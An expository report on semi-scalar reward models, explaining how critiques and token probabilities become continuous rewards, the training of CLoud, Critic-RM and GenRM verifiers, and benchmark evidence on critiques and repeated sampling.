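# Semi-scalar reward models and the limits of repeated sampling

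## What is a semi-scalar reward model?

A semi-scalar reward model is a language model that assesses an answer by producing both a critique, which describes the answer's merits and faults in text, and a reward, which is a continuous number. The reward comes either from a small extra output layer, called the reward head, or from the probability that the model gives to a chosen next token (a word or part of a word), such as "Yes". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) named this design in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the paper that presented the DeepSeek-GRM models. Because the critique can differ between runs, the model can judge the same answer many times and the rewards can be averaged. Liu and colleagues report that this average is only slightly more accurate than a single reward.

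### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models exist because most tasks have no automatic check for a good answer. Developers instead collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model generates both answers and human annotators rank them. The labels can also come from a model. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024), a model with 405 billion parameters chose between two answers from a model with 8 billion.

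In the classic design, a reward head sits on top of a pretrained language model and turns its final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to preferences. It sets the probability that one answer beats another to σ(d), where d is the difference between their rewards and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training then minimises, on average over all pairs, the loss

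$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one.

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference d is 1.5, so the implied probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to d has magnitude 1 − σ(d), so the wrongly ordered pair affects the update to the model's weights about four and a half times as strongly as the correctly ordered one.

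The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 means little until it is compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt. Mahan and colleagues note that this arbitrary offset can make later training harder, and that earlier work dealt with it by subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, developers often train without pairs. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe the standard method, which is to train a classifier on correct and incorrect solutions so that its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Researchers call such a model a verifier, though it does the same job as any other reward model.

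One of the two main uses of a finished reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective usually subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), to keep the language model close to its starting point. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), plain scalar models, which output a number and no text, are still standard for RLHF.

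The other use is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change any weights. A language model generates N candidate answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A conventional scalar model needs a separate pass to score each candidate (*You Only Judge Once*, 2026).

### Sampling, averaging and voting

At each step of writing, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

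$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

Here z_i is the raw score of token i and γ is the temperature, which the user sets. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Yes" with a raw score of 2 and "No" with a raw score of 1, the probability of "Yes" is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same text every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same input may differ at an early word and end in different verdicts.

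The idea of using this variety comes from work on reasoning problems. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced greedy decoding with sampling several chains of reasoning for the same question and keeping only the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that several different lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same right answer, whereas faulty ones lead to many different wrong answers.

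Reward models can borrow the procedure, with judgements in place of reasoning chains. How to combine the judgements depends on what they look like. If each of k judgements is a number, the natural rule is averaging:

$$S^* = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_i$$

If each judgement is a choice between answers, the rule is majority voting, which returns the answer chosen most often. Liu and colleagues use a third rule, summing, for their own models, which write whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A sum ranks answers exactly as an average does. Under either rule, a larger k increases the number of distinct values the result can take, which leaves fewer ties. One judgement has ten possible scores, while the sum of eight can be any whole number from 8 to 80.

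Papers in this area use terms loosely. Zhang and colleagues use "majority voting" for the mean probability of "Yes" over sampled rationales (32 by default). Ankner and colleagues call their mean of rewards "self-consistency". Liu and colleagues call every variant "voting", and "Voting@8" in their tables means the result after eight judgements.

Ankner and colleagues use N for both the number of critiques they sample and the number of candidate answers. To keep these separate, this report uses k for the number of judgements and N for the number of candidates. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B (N = 2), and three judgements that each score both (k = 3). A scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, while B scores 0.5 each time. B wins if the scores are averaged, by 0.50 to 0.43, but A wins a majority vote because it scored higher in two of the three judgements. The results differ because a vote uses only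 the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gap between them, which averaging takes into account.

Raising k adds judgements of the existing answers, while raising N adds new answers, which can improve the final pick even if the reward model judges each answer only once. When a model scores one answer at a time, the number of critiques per prompt is N times k, so 16 answers with 32 judgements each require 512 critiques.

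None of this applies to a plain scalar model, which computes its score in one pass without random sampling. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 100 scores from each of two models on the same prompt and response. The scores from ArmoRM, a scalar model, were identical, while those from DeepSeek-GRM-27B varied somewhat, entirely because of the decoding temperature. One example cannot show how much DeepSeek-GRM-27B's scores usually vary, but the scalar model's consistency follows from its design.

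### Three kinds of output, two ways of scoring

Liu and colleagues classify reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs a score S, which is a number or a list of numbers, one per answer. A generative model outputs a critique C, and a semi-scalar model outputs the pair (S, C). With a generative model, a short program extracts a reward for the training algorithm from the text, for instance by finding the written score "7". A semi-scalar model's score comes from a reward head or a token probability instead of the text, and can take any value in a continuous range.

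A second distinction concerns the form of the verdict. Pointwise scoring gives every answer a score of its own. Pairwise scoring selects the better of two answers, which means that it cannot rate an answer that stands alone and needs extra machinery for three or more. Crossing the two distinctions gives six cells, and Liu and colleagues place a known method in each:

| Output | Pointwise | Pairwise |
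|---|---|---|
| S (scalar) | Bradley–Terry reward model | PairRM |
| (S, C) (semi-scalar) | CLoud | LLM-as-a-Judge with a token probability as its score |
| C (generative) | DeepSeek-GRM | LLM-as-a-Judge |

PairRM takes both answers together and outputs one number, whose sign indicates the winner. CLoud, by Ankner and colleagues, generates a critique and then feeds it to a reward head. LLM-as-a-Judge prompts an ordinary language model to compare two answers and state which is better. It moves up a row if one uses the probability of the token that expresses the choice instead of the choice itself.

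Liu and colleagues devised this scheme to predict which models would benefit from extra computation at inference time. Their criterion is whether repeated sampling can produce different rewards for the same answer. It usually can't with scalar models, but in principle it can with semi-scalar models, because a new critique can change the reward.

### A label that not everyone uses

Several researchers whose models are labeled semi-scalar chose a different label themselves. Zhang and colleagues call their model GenRM and use the word "generative" in their title. Its score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Mahan and colleagues also use the name GenRM, for a model that compares the probabilities of two tokens, one for each answer. The name makes sense because neither model has a reward head, and both learn to judge the same way they learn to write,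 by predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues focus instead on the output, which is a continuous number.

This scheme does not clearly classify every model. The simplest version of GenRM answers "Yes" or "No" without writing a critique, so its score is a single fixed probability that repeated sampling cannot change. Only the version that first generates a chain of thought (written reasoning before the verdict) behaves like a semi-scalar model. The model of Mahan and colleagues is even harder to classify, because one can either read its token probabilities or count its choices, and their main published comparison takes a majority vote over 32 samples. Liu and colleagues group it with the semi-scalar models that use token probabilities in one appendix, and cite it as an example of a pairwise generative model in another.

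Later papers do not all use the term in the same way. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based learning, includes "semi-scalar" as one of three classes, but describes these models as usually having two heads, one for the number and one for the critique. That description fits CLoud but not GenRM. Researchers who build multimodal reward models, which judge answers about images or video, also use the term. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to classify the 28 models it tests, only one of which is semi-scalar. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) has the same three classes and also cites only one semi-scalar work.

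Other papers often use only two classes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, divides the field into discriminative models, which have a scoring head, and generative ones, and it counts token probabilities as generative outputs. *MSRL* (2026) makes the same split for multimodal models. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) classes CLoud as generative, although a reward head produces its score. Some papers recognise the mixed design but don't use Liu and colleagues' classification. *BaseReward* (2025) treats a critique followed by a reward head as a separate paradigm, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) presents its hybrid as an integration of scalar and generative models. The word "generative" in a title therefore doesn't reliably indicate how a model produces its reward, and a result for "generative reward models" in one paper may concern what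 another paper calls semi-scalar.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on repeated sampling comes from a few public tests. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model earns a point when it scores the chosen one higher, so blind guessing would get half of the examples right. Ankner and colleagues count 2,985 examples in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), so one percentage point is about thirty examples. The test has since become fairly easy. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

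PPE has one part that measures agreement with human preferences and another, PPE Correctness, that measures whether the reward model picks verifiably correct answers. RMB covers the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers. Liu and colleagues report accuracy at picking the best answer from a set on PPE, RMB and RewardBench.

ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding open-ended prompts, tests a reward model indirectly, through the answers it selects. Ankner and colleagues generated up to 16 answers to each prompt with a small model, used the reward model to choose one, and used a large model to judge how often the chosen answer beat a stronger competitor's. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains much harder ones at the level of high-school competitions. Both have known final answers, so an experimenter can count directly how many more problems a system solves when a reward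 model picks among its attempts.

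## How does a written critique become a number?

A language model can be described as having two parts. A large network, the trunk, turns the text so far into an internal state, and a small output layer, the language head, turns that state into probabilities for the next token. A classic reward model replaces the language head with a reward head, so it can no longer write. In CLoud (Critique-out-Loud), Ankner and colleagues kept the language head and added a reward head to the same trunk. They reasoned that a classic reward model has to evaluate an answer in one pass, whereas a model that first writes a critique can work through the answer step by step.

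The arithmetic inside a reward head can be very simple. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, uses a single linear layer:

$$r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here h_last is a long list of numbers representing the trunk's state at the last token of the text, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The models in *CRISP* write no critique, so their last token belongs to the answer. CLoud first samples a critique ĉ from its own distribution p(· | x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. Its reward head then computes r(x, y, ĉ) from all three texts.

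### Training CLoud

Ankner and colleagues took equal numbers of prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which cover chat, instruction following and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labelled the pairs of answers and wrote a critique of each one. They instructed the larger model to think hard about the good and bad parts of the answer, not to worry about being polite, and not to give a numerical score. They use these "oracle critiques", as they call them, as a substitute for human critiques.

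Training has three steps. In the first, the trunk and the language head learn to write critiques by imitating the oracle. The loss is the usual one for language models, summed over the tokens of both critiques:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(c_{w,t} \mid x, y_w, c_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \log p(c_{l,t} \mid x, y_l, c_{l,<t})$$

As before, w denotes the winning answer and l the losing one, and c_{<t} is the part of the critique before token t. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to each successive token of the oracle's critique.

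In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes its own critique of every answer in the training set. These critiques replace the oracle's, while the preference labels stay the same.

In the third step, Ankner and colleagues add the reward head and train the whole model on a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, \hat c_w) - r(x, y_l, \hat c_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

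The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss of a classic reward model, except that the reward now also depends on the critique. The second term, which this time uses the self-generated critiques, preserves the model's ability to write critiques. Without it, the trunk could adapt to the reward head alone and lose that ability. The weight λ balances the two terms. Of the values 0.75, 1 and 1.25, the highest worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model and the lowest for the 70-billion-parameter one, which suggests that no single value is best for every model.

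Neither term rewards a critique for leading to a correct score. The preference term treats the critiques as fixed input, and the other term measures only how well the model reproduces them. A critique that misses the decisive error therefore incurs no extra loss, as long as it resembles the critiques in the training set.

### One answer from prompt to reward

Ankner and colleagues print a few complete examples from RewardBench. One prompt is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The equation is x = 2/x − 1, or x² + x − 2 = 0, which has solutions 1 and −2, so the correct answer is −2. The rejected answer sets up the equation correctly but puts the wrong sign into the quadratic formula, obtains 2 and −1, and chooses −1. A simple check shows that this is wrong, because substituting −1 into the right-hand side gives −3.

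Given this prompt and the faulty answer, the 8-billion CLoud model's language head writes a critique of several paragraphs. The critique praises the step-by-step layout, suggests explaining the quadratic formula, and notes that the answer includes no check of its solution. But the critique doesn't include the check either, and even claims that −1 is the only valid solution. The reward head then outputs −0.0149. For the correct answer, the model writes a similar mix of praise and requests for more explanation, and the reward is 0.0027. The larger model's critique of the faulty answer also describes −1 as correct, but that model too scores the correct answer higher, at 0.0193 versus 0.0046.

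Taken at face value, these gaps are tiny. A difference of 0.0176 gives the preferred answer an implied probability of σ(0.0176) ≈ 0.504, barely above chance, but RewardBench still counts the pair as a full success. The example also shows that a correct ranking does not prove that the critique is correct.

### Gains over classic reward models

To measure what the critiques add, Ankner and colleagues trained classic and CLoud models on the same pairs, starting from the base versions of Llama-3 8B and 70B. They tuned the learning rate for both designs and trained every model with two random seeds. With one critique per answer, CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher than the classic model's at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B. It scored higher in all four categories at both sizes, and the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B classic model on Chat and Safety.

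The gains were smaller when the reward model selected answers. On ArenaHard, choosing the best of 16 answers with CLoud instead of a classic model raised the win rate by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger. ArenaHard has 500 prompts, so this is about nine extra wins at the smaller size and four or five at the larger. The win rate varied so much with which answers were drawn that Ankner and colleagues averaged it over four sets. CLoud matched or beat the classic model at every number of candidates they tried.

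Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labelled the training pairs, wrote the oracle critiques and also judged the final answers on ArenaHard. Both designs learned from its labels, but only CLoud also learned from its critiques, so part of CLoud's lead on ArenaHard may come from matching its preferences more closely. The RewardBench labels come from a different source, so CLoud's gains there are stronger evidence that critiques help.

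### Self-generated against borrowed critiques

The second training step replaces the oracle critiques with weaker ones that the model writes itself. To test whether this was necessary, Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the oracle critiques instead. At test time, this variant still wrote its own critiques, like any other CLoud model. Its average on RewardBench was 5.60 points lower than the standard model's at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 points lower at 70 billion. In best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, its win rate was lower by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively.

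These losses are large compared with the gains from critiques, so on these figures a reward head trained on the wrong critiques can do worse than one trained without any. Subtracting the losses from the gains puts the small model with borrowed critiques about one point below the classic reward model on RewardBench and about a point and a half below it on ArenaHard. The large model would still beat the classic model by nearly three points on RewardBench but would trail it slightly on ArenaHard.

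Ankner and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the critiques used in training and those the reward head receives in use. If the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques mention a calculation error almost only when there is one, the head learns to lower the reward sharply whenever a critique mentions an error. A small model's critiques report errors that don't exist and miss real ones, as the maths example shows, so the head would give these reports far too much weight. If the head is trained on the small model's critiques instead, it can learn how unreliable such reports are.

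The mismatch disappears if the stronger model continues to write the critiques after training. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had tried this arrangement three months before CLoud. Another language model writes a critique of each answer, and a plain scalar reward model reads the answer with the critique attached:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w{:}c_w) - r(x, y_l{:}c_l) - m\big)$$

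The colon means that one text follows the other, and m is a margin that grows with the difference the human annotator saw between the answers. The same model writes the critiques for training and testing, so at test time the reward head receives critiques similar to those it was trained on. However, a second, often much larger, model has to run every time the reward model scores an answer.

Ye and colleagues trained on only 5,000 pairs from human annotators. They compared six critique writers, ranging from the Llama 2 7B chat model to GPT-4 Turbo, and built reward models on three checkpoints. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, accuracy on the Reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 54.5% to 75.0% for the reward model built on Llama 2 7B, and from 71.8% to 85.3% for the one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. The paper's text gives average gains across RewardBench of 16 and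 14 points for these two models, but the category accuracies in its results table average out to gains of only 8.3 and 11.5 points. Even those averages are not very reliable, because with so little training data most of the models scored below chance on Chat.

Poor critiques lowered scores. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B fell from an average of 49.7% to 47.0% when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote the critiques. The effect of critiques also depended on the starting checkpoint. The third checkpoint, Command R, had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and a reward model built on it averaged 69.5% without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this average by less than a point, and those of the other five writers lowered it by about 4 to 8 points.

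Ye and colleagues also estimated how much annotation a critique can save. On the 35-billion-parameter base model, 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques did better than 200,000 pairs without any, which is the basis of their claim that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. The saving depends on which model writes the critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a model of about 100 billion parameters, 5,000 pairs matched roughly 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18 to one. At 200,000 pairs, reward models trained with and without Command R+ critiques performed about equally well.

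To check whether the critiques simply pass on the stronger model's opinion of which answer is better, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each answer from 0 to 10. On Reasoning, it gave the preferred answer a higher score in only 6.7% of pairs, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. Reward models that read Command R+'s critiques reached between 70% and 81%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Command R+, since its accuracy, far below 50%, suggests that many of its whole-number scores were ties, which counted as misses. But it illustrates a practical advantage of turning a critique into a continuous number, because a reward head hardly ever produces a tie.

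### Critic-RM: filtering before training

CLoud and the method of Ye and colleagues both need a stronger model, so the developers of the strongest model can't use them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement with Critic-RM, which they describe in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Like CLoud, Critic-RM writes a critique and then uses a reward head to compute a reward from it. But all of its training critiques come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same model that is then trained to be the reward model. The researchers use human preference labels to separate the good critiques from the bad.

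The model first writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each. Yu and colleagues use these scores only to filter the preference pairs, never as the reward. They keep a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. They then refine the remaining critiques in one of two ways. In the ranking version, the same model grades every critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep the best two. In the summary version, the model reads all ten and writes new critiques that keep the common points. The researchers assume that a mistaken objection will rarely appear in many of the ten.

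The mathematical justification treats the critique as a hidden step between the answer and the preference. Let q be the distribution from which the model draws critiques, and p* an ideal distribution of good ones. Yu and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to arrive at this training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, c_w, c_l)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c_w)\,\|\,p^*(c_w)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c_l)\,\|\,p^*(c_l)\big)$$

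The first term trains the model to give rewards that rank the answers correctly, given the critiques. The Kullback–Leibler terms train it to write critiques like the ideal ones. The distribution of ideal critiques, p*, is unknown, so Yu and colleagues use the filtered critiques in its place. They also reverse the direction of the divergence to keep the model from producing only a few stock critiques, which reduces these terms to the ordinary next-token loss on the filtered text.

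Critic-RM changes the weight λ during training, whereas CLoud keeps it constant. Yu and colleagues had noticed that a model benefits from seeing many critiques of the same answer, but that reward heads overfit if they see the same preference pairs more than once. They therefore minimise λℓ_c + (1 − λ)ℓ_r, where ℓ_c is the critique loss and ℓ_r the preference loss. In the first of two passes through the data, λ is 1 and the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, which gives the preference loss more weight. A constant weight and the opposite order both gave worse results.

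The training data combine public preference sets for chat, helpfulness, complex instructions and safety with synthetic pairs. For mathematics, Llama models attempted problems from GSM8K and MATH, and each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution. To make the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods on the same data and the same 70-billion model. With a single critique per answer, the RewardBench accuracies (in %) were as follows:

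| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, rebuilt | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud, rebuilt | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summary version | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking version | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

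Yu and colleagues describe Critic-RM's lead over the standard model as 3.7% to 4.7%. These are relative increases, equal to gains of 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement is in Safety, while the score on Chat, where the standard model makes few mistakes, fell slightly. A plain scalar model from Nvidia, with 340 billion parameters and different training data, scored 92.0, so a model can reach this level without critiques.

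The rebuilt CLoud is only 1.2 points better than the standard model, whereas Ankner and colleagues found a gain of 5.84 at the same size. The most likely reason is that their baseline was weaker. Their classic 70-billion model averaged about 77%, compared with 86.4% here, which left more room for improvement, and it started from a plain pretrained model instead of an instruction-tuned one. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern with Command R, and across all three papers, a critique helped most when the reward model was weak without it. Critic-RM's larger gain on the same strong baseline suggests that better critiques can recover some of that benefit, and its accuracy dropped when Yu and colleagues left out the filtering.

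Filtering brings back a mild form of the mismatch that CLoud avoids. The filter uses preference labels, which exist only for training data, so the reward head learns from critiques that agree with the labels more often than new critiques will. The results suggest that filtering helps more than this mismatch hurts, at least for the one model that Yu and colleagues tried.

Critic-RM also did better on data unlike its training set. On CrossEval, a benchmark that includes tasks combining several skills, its two versions averaged 73.0% and 74.7%, compared with 72.0% for CLoud and 70.1% for the standard model. Yu and colleagues tested the critiques separately on CriticBench, which measures how well a model tells right solutions from wrong ones. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 88.3 and 87.9 for the two versions of Critic-RM and 81.9 for CLoud. In one of the paper's printed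 examples, the prompt asks for a time when the writer had to make a difficult decision, and the rejected answer describes fixing a software bug. CLoud's critique praises the clear example, and the rejected answer gets a reward of 0.66, higher than the preferred answer's 0.46. Critic-RM's critique is that the story contains no difficult decision, and the rejected answer gets 0.07 and the preferred answer 0.97. Yu and colleagues picked this example to show their model at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

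Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in RewardBench that casts doubt on some of the maths results. In its mathematics subset, people wrote most of the preferred solutions and GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. The rejected solutions all end with a "# Answer" line, while the preferred ones mark the final answer differently. When Yu and colleagues gave both groups the same format, the standard model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the versions of Critic-RM lost less than a percentage point. The reciprocal problem in the CLoud paper appears to belong to this subset, and the 70-billion-parameter model's critique of the faulty answer includes a complaint about such a line. CLoud may therefore have ranked the two solutions correctly because of their format, without detecting the error in the algebra.

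### What later models kept

Several groups applied the combination of a critique and a reward head to models that judge answers about images. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 human annotators spent two months ranking answers and giving reasons. The reasons were accurate but short, and training on them directly brought little improvement, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new content. The scoring head then learned from these expanded critiques rather than the model's own, a choice that had hurt CLoud. The stated reason is that a model's own critiques are too noisy early in training. CLoud avoids this problem by teaching the model to write critiques before adding the reward head.

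*BaseReward* later compared this design with a plain scalar model on the same data of about 200,000 pairs. The critique model averaged 63.9% on Multimodal RewardBench against 64.5% for the scalar model, and 62.8% on VL-RewardBench against 75.6%. It was far better on safety and bias, with 78.5% against 42.9%, but much worse on mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques, and the paper notes that the human critiques in the original had worked slightly better. The test didn't include a variant with self-generated critiques, so it doesn't show whether critiques are unhelpful for such models or whether the reward head learned from the wrong ones. *BaseReward* dropped the critique and improved the head instead. Replacing the head's single linear layer with two layers and a nonlinear function between them raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%, with almost no extra computation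 per answer.

*MMC* (2025) kept both parts in a critic for models that reason about images. Its score head outputs a number at every token. A critique stays in its training set only if the model that gave the wrong answer, using the critique, corrects it in at least three of ten attempts. This differs from Critic-RM, which selects critiques that agree with a label.

A larger group of recent papers keeps the critique but drops the head. In *Think Twice* (2025), the model examines a pair of answers in two rounds of writing and ends with a "1" or a "2", which a program reads from the text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes models whose critique leads to a written label, A or B, and *EnGRICH* (October 2026) also works with critiques that end in such a verdict. These are generative reward models in Liu and colleagues' sense. Plain heads without critiques are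 also still in use, as *CRISP* shows.

The closest recent relative of CLoud is LatentRM, from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026). It too produces written reasoning before a scalar reward, and like Critic-RM it treats the text as a hidden step. The difference lies in how the model learns to write. CLoud imitates existing critiques and Critic-RM imitates a filtered selection, whereas LatentRM learns its reasoning from the preference labels alone, by maximising the probability of the correct preference summed over all the reasoning traces z that the model might write:

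$$p(\text{preference} \mid \text{input}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{input})\; p(\text{preference} \mid \text{input}, z)$$

Suppose the model has only two possible traces and writes each half the time. The scoring part gives the correct preference a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.3 after the second. Weighting each probability by one half gives a sum of 0.6, of which the first trace contributes 0.45. Training to increase the sum therefore makes the model write the first trace more often. CLoud's loss would treat both traces as equally good targets if both were in its training set, even though the second leads the reward head to the wrong answer. Real text has far too many possible traces to sum over, so training has to approximate the sum.

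## How does the probability of a token become a reward?

A semi-scalar model without a reward head gets its reward from the language head. For instance, the reward can be the probability of "Yes" after a yes-or-no question about an answer. Zhang and colleagues use this method to check solutions to mathematics problems, and Mahan and colleagues use a similar method to compare two answers. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with several rating tokens gives a graded score.

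### The probability of "Yes"

Suppose the language head gives a raw score, or logit, of 3.0 to "Yes", 1.5 to "No" and −1.0 to "The", and that every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1, the softmax exponentiates these logits to get 20.09, 4.48 and 0.37. It then divides each by their total, 24.94, to get probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

A model that has learned to write only "Yes" or "No" at this point gives almost no probability to other tokens. With two tokens left, the softmax reduces to

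$$p(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

which here is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. This is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the logits of two tokens instead of the rewards of two answers.

The simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two verifiers, the direct verifier, uses this probability as its score for a solution y to a problem x:

$$r_{\text{Direct}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

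Here I is the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". For best-of-N selection, the probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word itself because it can rank solutions that would get the same answer. If the model would answer "Yes" to two solutions, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, the first ranks higher.

The direct verifier is similar to a conventional one. Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which they call a discriminative verifier, also starts from a pretrained language model and applies the logistic function to the logit of one special token. The two perform about equally well, with the direct verifier slightly ahead on some tasks. The benefit of using ordinary tokens is that the model can still write out a check of the solution before it answers the question.

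Their second verifier, GenRM-CoT, does this. Given the instruction "Let's verify step by step", it samples a written verification v and then answers the same question:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

I_CoT is the instruction. The verification has the same role as the critique in CLoud. By default, GenRM-CoT's results are averaged over 32 verifications, so its lead over other verifiers usually reflects both the written reasoning and the averaging.

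### Training on filtered verifications

Both verifiers learn by ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}})$$

The first term trains the direct verifier to predict "Yes" or "No", and GenRM-CoT to predict a verification followed by "Yes" or "No". The second term trains the same model to write correct solutions. This is meant to teach the model something useful for checking, whereas CLoud's extra loss term preserves an ability that the model would otherwise lose. Adding the second term improved verification on every task that Zhang and colleagues tried, although too large a share of solution-writing lowered accuracy. They set λ to 1/4 for grade-school mathematics. Training on verification also made the model better at writing solutions.

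GenRM-CoT learns from written verifications, and for GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them. They showed Gemini a reference solution alongside each solution it checked, so that it could find the first wrong step by comparison. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. Selecting verifications only by whether their final verdict was right would have kept many with bad reasoning, because a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" is right half the time.

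They then filtered the results twice. First, they kept a verification only if its verdict agreed with an automatic check of the solution's final answer. That check also makes mistakes. It can reject a correct answer in an unusual format or accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. To catch such cases, the researchers dropped a solution unless more than half of its verifications agreed with the check. Using a reference improved the trained verifier considerably, and so did training on several verifications of each solution, perhaps because errors in one are unlikely to recur in the others.

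The verifier is never given a reference solution, in training or in use. Its output still contains lines headed "Expected Answer", a format it learned from Gemini's texts. To fill them in, it in effect solves the problem again, step by step, and compares the result with the solution it is checking.

### A wrong solution that looks right

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The task is to find how much he saves by switching.

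The solution being tested calculates the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8. It then adds $10 for Netflix and subtracts the $18 total from $60 to get $42. This is wrong because the word "each" means that the $10 price applies to both bundled services. Together they cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 including Netflix and saves $34.

The discriminative verifier gives this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT's verification accepts the cable price, marks the $8 as incorrect, works out the $16 and ends with "No". Its average score over 32 verifications is 0.0015. The 32 scores therefore add up to about 0.05, so none of the verifications can have given "Yes" a probability above 5%.

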